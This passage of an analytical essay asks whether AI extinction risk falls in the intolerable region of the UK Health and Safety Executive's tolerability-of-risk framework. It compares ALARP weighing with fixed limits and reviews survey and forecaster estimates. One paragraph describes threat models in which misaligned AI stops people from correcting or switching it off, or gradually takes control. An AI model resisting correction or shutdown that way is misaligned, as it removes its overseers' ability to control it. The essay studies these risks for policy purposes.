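# Does AI Extinction Risk Belong in the Intolerable Region of the Tolerability of Risk Framework?

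## What is the tolerability of risk framework, and which risks does it rule out?

The tolerability of risk framework sets out how to decide how much danger an activity may impose on people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, published it in 1988 for nuclear power stations and extended it in 2001 to work hazards in general. The framework sorts risks into three regions. Risks in the bottom region are so low that HSE usually requires nothing more to reduce them. People may run risks in the middle region for a benefit, provided that those in charge keep the risks as low as they reasonably can. HSE rules out risks in the top region whatever the benefit, unless someone can make the activity safer or show exceptional reasons for keeping it.

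Some researchers think AI could cause human extinction, and it is hard to say how anyone should weigh a loss of that size against the good the technology might do. HSE did not design its framework for AI, but if the risk belongs in the intolerable region, nobody has to do that weighing. A prohibition would follow from a rule that HSE already applies to ordinary dangers, and supporters of the prohibition would not need to treat extinction as infinitely bad. Whether the risk belongs there depends on exactly what HSE wrote and why.

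### From a mine roadway to nuclear power

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith set out how a mine owner must decide whether a precaution is reasonably practicable. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may omit the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The case concerned Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, who died when a mass of material fell on him from the side of an underground roadway. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, and their only defence was that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that if it had to shore up this roadway, it would have to shore up all of them, which would cost too much. The argument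 failed because only some roadways needed support and the Board had never worked out which.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies the same idea to British employers' general duties, requiring them to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists prefer the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE treats the two as equivalent. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, illustrates the test with two deliberately extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly proportionate. Between such extremes, the test favours safety. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a precaution when its benefits exceed its costs, but under ALARP an employer may have to pay for a precaution even when its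 costs exceed its benefits. The larger the risk, the more the costs must exceed the benefits before the employer can refuse. The employer's wealth does not affect the calculation.

The *Edwards* test, however, sets no upper limit on risk. An employer who has spent as much on safety as the test requires has complied, even if what remains is still dangerous. For some hazards, British regulators had added a limit. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) explains that for asbestos, lead and radioactive materials, regulators fix a level of personal exposure that no employer may exceed, then require each employer to do better than that level wherever reasonably practicable. The tolerability framework applies the same two rules to risk generally, with a fixed limit and ALARP operating below it.

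HSE wrote the 1988 document because Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in his 1986 report that it publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public could tolerate. He thought that risk should be evaluated on the basis of public opinion, and that the public had too little information to form an opinion. HSE recalled that both this attitude and the word "tolerable" were new. Many experts had believed that the risk figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp, and some said openly that discussing them would only provoke objections. The HSE official William Holmes, giving his personal views in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, writes that the document addressed the need to move beyond the idea that things are either safe or unsafe, and that its philosophy has since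 won considerable acceptance from other regulators and industries. A second inquiry, under Michael Barnes, examined the document closely when it considered a new reactor at Hinkley Point, and HSE issued a revised edition in 1992.

HSE then published the general version in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It is still current, and in June 2025 HSE announced that it was turning the framework into webpages and did not intend to change its principles. The framework's use in the nuclear sector is less settled. In March 2026 the government told the UK Parliament that an independent expert panel would review how nuclear regulators and industry interpret it. The review is part of a package of nuclear reforms, and 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) reports that the government considers the existing regime fragmented, duplicative and unduly risk-averse.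 If the panel changes anything, it will probably loosen how the framework is applied.

### Hazard, risk and societal concerns

HSE defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone, or something people value, in a specified way. Water on a staircase is a hazard. The risk it poses depends on how many people use the stairs and how badly a fall would hurt them. In everyday speech, people often confuse chance with severity. In HSE's example, spectators watching a racehorse approach a high fence may call the jump risky because a fall would be nasty, even if they don't think one is likely. An estimate of risk has to treat the event, its probability and its severity separately.

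Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given hazard kills a given person, so it depends on which person is chosen. The chance of dying in a hang-glider is tiny when averaged over the whole country, but much higher for a hang-glider pilot. Regulators therefore usually calculate the risk to a hypothetical person who stands in some fixed relation to the hazard. For a nuclear site, HSE says this might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, or someone who eats as much as anyone plausibly could of the local food that discharges affect most. Using a hypothetical person also prevents an employer from making a dangerous job look safe by dismissing workers every few months and spreading the exposure over their replacements.

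Societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people. In 1988 HSE used the term more broadly, to cover all the harm a major accident could do to society, including deaths, abandoned land, lost investment and political shock. In 2001 it narrowed the term to multiple deaths and made it part of a wider category, societal concerns. These arise from hazards that could provoke a social or political response and discredit the institutions responsible for protecting people. Such hazards are often hard to judge by intuition, affect vulnerable groups, or put some people (perhaps a later generation) at risk while others benefit. A hazard can raise societal concerns without killing many people. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for commercial providers of certain adventure activities, although the consultation paper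 noted that deaths had historically been rare.

### What a regulator asks in each region

HSE draws the framework as an inverted triangle. Height represents individual risk and societal concerns combined, so either can move an activity towards the top.

The intolerable region, which the 2001 text labels "unacceptable", lies above an upper boundary. HSE would rule out an activity in this region "as a matter of principle" unless the activity can be changed to bring its risk below the boundary or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The employer's costs do not affect this decision. HSE wrote in the nuclear document that, for the more serious risks, an employer must meet basic standards even if doing so would put it out of business.

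Benefits start to count in the tolerable region, which lies below the upper boundary. People tolerate these risks in return for jobs, cheaper goods, convenience, or supplies of electricity, food and water. HSE expects the risks to be properly assessed using the best available science, kept as low as reasonably practicable, and reviewed periodically to take account of new knowledge and techniques. Employers must spend more on reducing risks that are higher in the region. Just under the upper boundary, HSE expects considerable effort even for a marginal reduction, and the employer can stop only when the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Near the bottom of the region, it may not be worth spending anything.

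In both documents, HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of a benefit, while watching it and reducing it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands. Society as a whole may tolerate a risk that some of its members would refuse.

Risks in the broadly acceptable region are about as small as those people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually press for further reductions, although the legal duty to take any reasonably practicable precaution still applies. HSE generally aims to bring every risk down to this region or to the lower end of the tolerable region.

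### Why equity governs the top region

The framework's structure comes from research into how safety and environmental regulators make decisions. HSE reports three "pure" criteria. Under an equity-based criterion, everyone has an unconditional right to certain levels of protection, which in practice usually becomes a maximum risk that nobody may be made to bear. Under a utility-based criterion, regulators compare the cost of a precaution with the monetary value of its benefit and look for a particular balance, which may be skewed towards safety, as in *Edwards*. Under a technology-based criterion, employers must use state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

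HSE found fault with each of the three criteria when used alone. Technology-based rules could force a furniture workshop to adopt the clean rooms of a medicine factory. Equity-based limits can lead regulators to rely on unrealistic worst-case scenarios, causing needless alarm and expense. (This objection will matter for AI, because sceptics often say that extinction is such a scenario.) Utility-based rules ignore the view that some hazards are simply wrong to accept, and they set no upper bound on risk. HSE therefore combined the criteria, so that equity governs the top region, utility predominates in the two below, and technology-based standards supplement both throughout.

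HSE does not fully explain why equity governs the top region, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A cost-benefit sum adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a big enough gain to many people can justify almost any danger to a few. HSE gives the example of a dam, where people living nearby face the danger of its failure while people further away share in the benefits. If those nearby complained, a regulator who used utility alone could point to the size of the benefit. But a right to protection belongs to each person separately, and a benefit to somebody else does not cancel it. Benefits therefore cannot justify a risk above the line, where someone's minimum protection is at stake, and are weighed only below it, where everyone already has that minimum.

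### Where the limits came from

A right to a certain level of protection can't be applied until someone specifies the level. HSE based its limit for workers on the risks that people in British industry already faced. In the nuclear document, HSE named offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers among the riskier groups in risky industries, and concluded that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest chance of death that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced a higher risk. HSE therefore used 1 in 1,000 a year as the line between what is just tolerable over a large part of a working life and what is not.

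HSE judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, and settled on 1 in 10,000 a year from any single large hazardous plant. People demand far more protection from dangers that others impose on them than from those they choose, which explains why the limit is stricter but not why the factor is ten. HSE observed that the limit happened to equal the average yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident, which makes it look reasonable, but HSE did not derive the limit from that comparison. The boundary of the broadly acceptable region is much lower, at 1 in a million a year for both workers and the public. That is roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, a risk that does not lead people to change their behaviour.

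Barnes wanted stricter figures. He proposed 1 in 100,000 for members of the public near the Hinkley Point reactor. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because designers could meet it, but refused to make it the limit for every industry. HSE also rejected his figure of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker as a standard of tolerability, since a company could shift the average by changing who it counted. The limits are therefore the highest risks HSE would tolerate in any industry, not targets for a good plant.

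HSE calls these limits guidelines to be used sensibly rather than rigid benchmarks, and concedes that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 14,600 mining and quarrying workers and 1 in 21,400 construction workers died at work, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. A hazard dangerous enough to breach the individual limits will usually have raised societal concerns as well, and those often decide whether the risk is tolerated (HSE has a separate limit for single accidents that kill many people). The derivation of the limits also has a gap, because the fact that miners in the 1980s bore a certain risk does not show that anyone was right to impose it on them. HSE would presumably reply that it never claimed to settle that question. In 1988 it left the final judgement on tolerability to the people who have to bear the risk, acting through public discussion and Parliament.

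### Four ways into the intolerable region

Together, the two documents give four ways for a risk to be intolerable, and exceeding a numerical limit is only one of them. First, the chance of death may be too high for the people exposed, which is what the individual limits measure. Second, the outcome may be too extreme. HSE believes that society regards some consequences as unacceptable "however small the likelihood", and as early as 1988, under its tests, a risk had to be refused altogether if either the risk was too great or the outcome was unacceptable. Third, there may be no controls that anyone could trust to work, as with 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that Britain banned in 1967 because exposure to it is so hard to control. Fourth, the public may refuse the risk through democratic processes, even where experts consider the controls adequate. A ban on employing under-18s in certain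 work with lead is based partly on such concerns. HSE describes activities that meet either of the last two conditions as relatively rare.

### The risk in question

AI extinction risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction. Many estimates of catastrophic risk from AI also include permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future for good. Researchers who expect either outcome point out that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at almost everything, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to make such systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A system with different aims could have reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, and might be capable enough to succeed. Some researchers also describe a slower route, in which governments and companies hand one decision after another to AI until people can no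 longer take them back.

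## How does ruling a risk out differ from giving it infinite weight?

Someone who wants to prohibit a technology because it might kill everyone can argue that extinction is so bad that no benefit could make up for any chance of it, which amounts to giving it infinite weight. Or they can argue that the chance is higher than anyone may impose on other people. HSE's upper boundary supports the second argument. The two are easy to confuse because under both, even an enormous benefit fails to justify the risk. But if the risk is small enough to fall below the limit on what people may impose, the second argument no longer rules the technology out, while the first still does.

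### Two decision rules

The first rule is weighing, which HSE applies in the tolerable region. Suppose a safeguard costs C. The operator has to adopt it if

C ≤ D × Δp × N × V

Here Δp is the amount by which the safeguard cuts the yearly probability of an accident, N is the number of people the accident would kill, V is the value of preventing one fatality, and D is the disproportion factor, which weights the comparison towards safety. In 2001 HSE set V at about £1 million. This figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, and HSE stressed that it is not the price of anyone's life.

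HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft guide to judging employers' calculations, applies this rule to a chemical plant. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 240, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. HSE multiplies that probability by the value of the deaths and injuries and by the plant's 25-year life, and finds that eliminating the explosion would be worth £8,200. It then applies a factor of 10, which it says is unlikely to be exceeded, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend about £82,000, a sum that is small because the explosion is so improbable.

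The second rule is the boundary rule. A regulator compares the yearly risk, p, with a limit, p*. If p is above p*, the activity must stop until somebody reduces the risk to the limit, however expensive that is. If p is at or below p*, the regulator moves on to weighing. For AI extinction risk, p* is set here at 1 in 10,000 a year, HSE's limit for a member of the public. An event that kills everyone kills each person, so its probability is part of each person's individual risk. HSE states in the checklist that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, so an operator above the limit can't use the first rule to avoid stopping.

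### Raising the factor to infinity

The disproportion factor D and the value of human life V appear in the weighing rule only as parts of a product, so making either one infinite has the same effect. If a safeguard has a finite price and reduces the probability at all, a large enough D makes the rule require it. As D goes to infinity, the rule therefore requires every such safeguard, however expensive it is and however little it reduces the risk.

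The rule applies however small the risk already is, because the formula contains the change in the risk and not its level. A developer that had brought the risk down to one in a trillion would still have to spend another trillion pounds to remove a thousandth of what was left, and then look for the next safeguard. The rule also would not help the developer choose between safeguards. If the weight is literally infinite, halving the risk and reducing it by a billionth are both infinitely valuable, so a developer that can afford only one has no reason to prefer halving it. A ban on AI might also slightly raise the chance of extinction, for instance if AI would have helped to stop a pandemic. There would then be infinite weights on both sides of the calculation, and it would give no answer.

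Under the boundary rule, D is finite below the limit, so the operator eventually reaches a safeguard that costs too much for what it achieves, and may decline it.

### What each rule demands

Under the weighing rule, preventing the deaths of all 8.2 billion or so people alive is worth £8,200 trillion, at £1 million each. Halving a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 removes a chance of 1 in 2,000, which is worth £4.1 trillion, or £500 per person. Halving a yearly risk of 1 in a billion is worth £4.1 million, or a twentieth of a penny per person. These are the values of one year's reduction, so a safeguard that lasted longer would be worth more.

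| Rule | Yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 | Yearly risk of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing with a factor of 10 | Pay up to £41 trillion to halve the risk. If halving it costs more, carry on without. | Pay up to £41 million to halve the risk. If halving it costs more, carry on without. |
| Weighing with an infinite factor | Pay any price to halve the risk, then any price for the next reduction. | Pay any price to halve the risk, then any price for the next reduction. |
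| Limit of 1 in 10,000, then a factor of 10 | Stop until the risk is at least ten times lower. | Pay up to £41 million to halve the risk. If halving it costs more, carry on without. |

With a factor of 10, a developer facing the larger risk may have to spend a very large amount. But if the only effective safeguard costs £42 trillion, the developer is allowed to refuse it and keep exposing everyone to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year. The limit forbids this. It also makes halving the risk inadequate, since 1 in 2,000 is still five times too high. At 1 in a billion, the limit has no effect, and the first and third rules give the same result. A risk that low is far inside the broadly acceptable region, where HSE would not usually press for even the £41 million. Only the infinite factor leads to the same instruction in both columns.

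The figures are illustrative. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 for each fatal injury in 2025 prices. At that value, halving the larger risk is worth about £9.3 trillion and halving the smaller one about £9.3 million. About a quarter of the new value consists of financial costs such as lost output, insurance and the administration of benefits claims, which mean little if nobody is left to bear them. The rest represents the loss of a life, and HSE has long derived such values from what people would pay to avoid small risks to themselves while society carries on. Multiplying by 8.2 billion also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. A different value would change every sum in the table but not the instruction to stop.

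### The cost of a safeguard and the benefits of the activity

HSE uses the word "benefit" in two senses, and confusing them makes the upper boundary look stranger than it is. In a cost-benefit analysis, the benefits of a safeguard are the deaths and injuries it prevents. When HSE says that a risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, it means the benefits of the dangerous activity, such as the electricity from a power station.

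Below the boundary, the operator weighs the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents, and the value of the activity does not enter directly into that comparison. In the nuclear document, HSE says that a safety regulator is concerned only with whether making a power station safer is worth the extra expense, not with whether the station's overall benefits exceed its costs. The operator can also count only a fairly narrow range of costs. Under HSE's checklist, an employer can include production it loses for good, but if production is only deferred, as when oil stays in the field while engineers work on the platform, it can count little more than the interest. It may not count costs that fall on other people. By these rules, a developer that delayed an AI model for six months of testing could include some lost revenue, but not the loss to patients who would wait longer for a medicine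 the model might help discover.

If someone treats stopping the activity altogether as one of the safeguards, the activity's benefits do count, because they are what people would lose by stopping. A regulator deciding whether to ban a product may count a wider range of losses than an employer can. HSE includes lost convenience and reduced choice for consumers and businesses.

Suppose AI would bring gains of £100 trillion a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000. The weighing rule values removing that risk at £8.2 trillion. Multiplying by a factor of 10 gives £82 trillion, which is less than the gains, so the activity may continue. If the gains were £50 trillion, it would have to stop. A large enough benefit can outweigh any risk if the factor is finite, but an infinite factor would require AI to stop even at a risk of 1 in a billion, whatever the benefit. The boundary rule forbids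 the activity at 1 in 1,000 whether the gains are £50 trillion or £100 trillion, and allows it at 1 in a billion. The formula can't settle the moral question of whether anyone ought to disregard £100 trillion.

### Is the boundary a jump or the end of a slope?

The disproportion factor has been constant so far, but under ALARP it rises with the risk. Even with a constant factor, an employer would spend more to halve a large risk than a small one, because halving the large one removes more risk. When HSE says in the nuclear document that employers should spend "proportionately" more on higher risks, it means they should also pay more to remove the same amount of risk when the risk starts higher.

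HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis give rough values for the disproportion factor, which its nuclear directorate took from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public it is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million is worth £8.2 billion before any factor applies. If the risk starts at 1 in 20,000, close to the limit, the developer would have to pay up to £82 billion for the safeguard under a factor of 10. If the risk starts at 1 in 500,000, the maximum would be £16.4 billion under a factor of 2, although the safeguard does the same amount of good. HSE cites research suggesting that people will pay more for a given reduction when the risk they face is greater.

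If the factor climbs as the risk approaches the boundary, the boundary might just be the point where the factor becomes infinite. One formula that behaves this way is D = 1 ÷ (1 − p/p*), where D is the factor, p is the risk and p* is the boundary. The factor is 2 halfway to the boundary, 10 at 90% of it and 100 at 99%, and it has no finite value at the boundary itself. On this view, weighing is the only rule, and a prohibition is weighing with an infinite factor.

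HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals and since withdrawn, gives this view some support. HSE says that operators must reduce intolerable risks almost regardless of cost, which implies a factor that is "very high, or infinite", but adds in the same sentence that gross disproportion does not apply in that region. For the tolerable region, it assumes a minimum factor of 1, reports a suggested maximum of 10, and admits that it is unclear how the factor rises between them. The nuclear document also points to a finite maximum, because HSE lets even an employer just below the limit refuse a grossly disproportionate expense. If the factor approached infinity near the limit, no expense there could be grossly disproportionate. HSE's texts therefore fit better with a factor that rises to about 10 at the limit,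 beyond which costs are not weighed at all, than with one that rises towards infinity.

In a draft of its cost-benefit principles, HSE (2004) described the reduction of risks above the boundary as "irrespective of cost and without the test of gross disproportion". The version now on its website omits those words, though the 2001 framework has the same effect.

Ruling a risk out and giving it infinite weight have different consequences when no safeguard works. With infinite weight, an operator must buy every safeguard that exists. It has then complied and, unless stopping counts as a safeguard, may carry on however dangerous the activity remains. If the risk is ruled out, the activity must stop. In the nuclear document, HSE writes that some risks are so large that people would take preventive measures whatever the cost, "or the risk not run". Nobody has to pay an unlimited sum, since an operator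 who finds safety too expensive can give up the activity. For AI, which still lacks reliable safeguards, not running the risk may be the more realistic option.

A jump has the awkward effect of treating almost identical risks very differently. Suppose the cheapest way to halve a yearly extinction risk costs £5 trillion. At just under 1 in 10,000, halving the risk is worth about £410 billion, or £4.1 trillion with a factor of 10. Both figures are below the cost, so the developer may refuse and continue. At just over 1 in 10,000, the developer must stop, even though no one could estimate the risk precisely enough to tell the two cases apart. The effect is milder than it looks, because someone just above the line needs only a slight reduction to get back under it, and HSE asks people to apply its limits with common sense. A sharp change also makes sense if the limit protects a right to a minimum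 level of safety, since whether a person has that minimum doesn't depend on what it costs to provide.

### Can ALARP cope with infinite severity?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss the problem of infinite weight in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, their paper on safety cases for advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe or total disempowerment, they argue, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this difficulty because the risk owner, the person or body responsible for accepting the risk, might still choose to deploy the system if further efforts to limit the risk would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained.

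This does not work as it stands. If V is infinite in the weighing rule, any reduction in the probability is worth an infinite amount, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The disproportion factor doesn't help, because it multiplies the value of the reduction and so favours safety even more. Declining to deploy the system would also remove some of the risk at a finite cost, so the rule would require that too. Combining infinite severity with ALARP therefore leads to the opposite of the conclusion Feakins and his colleagues draw.

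Feakins and colleagues could reply that ALARP rarely involves multiplying anything. This is true, and probably the best defence of their position. HSE expects most employers to comply by following established good practice, and says that a sensible judgement about cost and risk often needs no explicit valuation. But HSE also says that major investments typically require some comparison of costs and risks where good practice is not established. Feakins and colleagues observe that advanced AI lacks the well-established regulations and standards that other industries rely on, so for now a developer could not avoid the comparison by pointing to accepted practice.

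An informal judgement that a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate also implies a finite value for extinction, because no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to a reduction in the chance of an infinite loss. Suppose a developer refuses to spend £1 billion on a safeguard that would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. If the refusal is consistent with the weighing rule, then D × N × V must be less than £1,000 trillion, or about £122,000 for each person alive, including the disproportion factor. HSE's 2001 value with a factor of 10 would be £10 million for each person.

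The upper boundary, which Feakins and colleagues do not mention in their discussion of ALARP, solves part of the problem. The regulator can prohibit a risk above it by comparing p with p*, without assigning extinction any value, finite or infinite. The risk owner then no longer has the option of deploying regardless. Below the boundary, though, the operator must again weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, and if V is still infinite, must buy every available safeguard. This is true even in the broadly acceptable region, because the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions continues there, and with infinite severity every precaution with a finite cost would be reasonably practicable. ALARP can therefore justify carrying on below the boundary only if extinction has a finite value.

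The deaths of 8.2 billion people would be an immense but finite loss, and the difficulty is in choosing a number for it. Someone who counts future generations might multiply the loss by a million, which would raise the value of halving a 1 in a billion risk from £4.1 million to £4.1 trillion. At values like that, weighing the risk would justify nearly the same precautions as giving it infinite weight, even at tiny probabilities. People who disagree about how much the future matters will therefore disagree about almost every safeguard when the yearly risk is below the boundary of 1 in 10,000. They can still agree that the activity must stop if they agree that the risk is above that boundary.

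## Does AI extinction risk exceed the framework's numerical limits?

HSE has two numerical limits that might apply to extinction. The first limits a member of the public's risk of death to 1 in 10,000 a year, and the second limits how often a single accident may kill a large number of people. For an event that kills everyone, the second limit is about 80 million times stricter than the first. Most published estimates of the risk from AI exceed both limits, but some forecasters put it below the first. Nobody produced any of these estimates in the way HSE expects of a nuclear operator.

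### The individual limit when everyone is exposed

Extinction would kill everyone, so its full yearly probability counts towards each person's individual risk. A risk that stayed at the limit would add up to about 0.1% over a decade and 1% over a century. For a population of 8.2 billion, a risk at the limit equals 820,000 expected deaths a year, although the actual number would be zero in almost every year.

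HSE set its limit with a much smaller group in mind than the whole population, because only the few people closest to a chemical works or a nuclear station face anything like the maximum risk from it. In 1992 HSE estimated that most people living near a modern nuclear station faced a yearly risk of about 1 in a million, and that people elsewhere in Britain faced far less. If 1,000 neighbours of a plant all faced the full risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, one of them would die every ten years on average. Extinction would kill everyone, so the whole population faces the maximum risk.

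One hazard in HSE's 2001 figures reaches nearly the whole population. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people in Great Britain each year, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. HSE took enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were endangering their tenants, often young people, by skipping cheap safety checks. A risk of 1 in 10,000 across the same population would be about 150 times larger. HSE also accepts that a low average risk to each person can be unacceptable because of "the totality of such risks across the affected population".

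The limit also applies to one plant at a time. If five companies each imposed a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction, each would comply, but everyone would face a total risk of about 1 in 2,000. For large nuclear accidents, HSE said the relevant risk is the total from all reactors, since any of them could be the source. So 1 in 10,000 is the most lenient limit the framework could plausibly set for extinction, and a risk below it might still be too high.

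### The limit for accidents that kill many people

Under HSE's other limit, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. This is an FN criterion, where F is the frequency of such accidents and N the number of deaths. It comes from HSE's study of the risk of major accidents to people living near the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. The study led to safety improvements, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE then used that judgement as its benchmark for other sites. Like the limit for workers, this limit is based on a risk that people were already living with.

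The benchmark covers one size of accident. To find the limit for a larger one, someone has to decide how quickly the permitted frequency should fall as the deaths rise. The simplest rule is inverse proportion, which a government advisory committee adopted when it studied the transport of dangerous substances:

F = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ N)

An accident that kills 500 people may then happen no more than once in 50,000 years, and one that kills 5,000 no more than once in 500,000 years. For 8.2 billion deaths, the limit is 1 in 820 billion a year. At every point on this line, the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths equals one expected death per century. The individual limit, applied to 8.2 billion people, would allow 820,000 expected deaths a year. For an accident that kills everyone exposed to it, the two limits agree when 100 people are exposed, and the gap between them grows as more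 people are added.

Some people think that one accident killing 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents killing one person each. They can express this by raising the fraction 50 ÷ N to a power above 1, which makes the line steeper. The limit for extinction then falls to about 1 in 10 quadrillion a year with a power of 1.5, and about 1 in 130 quintillion a year with a power of 2.

The starting point is uncertain too. In 2001 HSE gave the Canvey benchmark as 50 deaths, but its 1992 account of the transport study gave it as 500, at the same frequency. Starting from 500 deaths makes the limit for extinction ten times higher, at 1 in 82 billion, but this hardly affects whether AI extinction risk exceeds it.

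None of these extrapolations deserves much trust. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extinction differs from a chemical plant accident much more than a burst dam does. HSE's chart of the Canvey line is marked only up to 1,000 deaths, and extinction would kill 8.2 million times as many people.

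Nobody could show that they had met such a limit, either. In 1992 HSE wrote that one failure in 10,000 demands was the best reliability anyone could justifiably claim for safety software in a reactor. Hardly anyone has tried to establish a probability as low as 1 in 820 billion, apart from the physicists who have assessed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. If regulators enforced the extrapolated limit, they would have to stop every activity that could conceivably cause extinction, and they could not use the limit to tell the dangerous ones from the rest.

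Even without extrapolation, the limit for killing 8.2 billion people cannot be more generous than the limit for killing a few hundred. When HSE compared nuclear accidents with Canvey Island, it considered ones that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people. In 1988 it concluded that one "considerable accident" every 10,000 years would be just tolerable from a whole programme of modern reactors. The limit for extinction must therefore be 1 in 10,000 a year or stricter, as the individual limit also implies.

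Standards in other industries suggest that 1 in 10,000 is not a demanding figure. In the United States, guidance for aircraft designers calls for catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, an aircraft flying nonstop for a year would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the country's large dams, accepts a lower probability of failure as the number of likely deaths rises.

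### What people have estimated

The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025, and researchers rely on the answers from 2023. That year 2,778 AI researchers took part, and 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

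This question has no time limit. Another version covered the next 100 years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, gives the mean answer as 14.4%. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if somebody built AI that could outperform humans at every task. This is a conditional probability, so it can't be compared with the others unless someone also estimates the chance of building such AI.

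In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and their median answer was 10%. This adds little evidence about the danger. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. Before the discussion at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a similar question, and the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference between the audience and the AI researchers to audience members having chosen to attend. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the existential risk and AI safety communities gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People seldom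 join those communities unless they already think the danger is serious.

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. The 3% cannot be converted into a yearly risk, because it is a share of people, and a person's greatest worry need not be the outcome with the highest stakes. Someone could think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

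Forecasters with no professional stake in AI tend to give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Excluding seven participants who answered zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced faster than most people expected.

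Individual researchers disagree even more. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, at below 0.01%.

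### Extinction, disempowerment and takeover

Many of these people were estimating different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation as a whole at between 10% and 25%. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Both statements appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and neither mentions human extinction.

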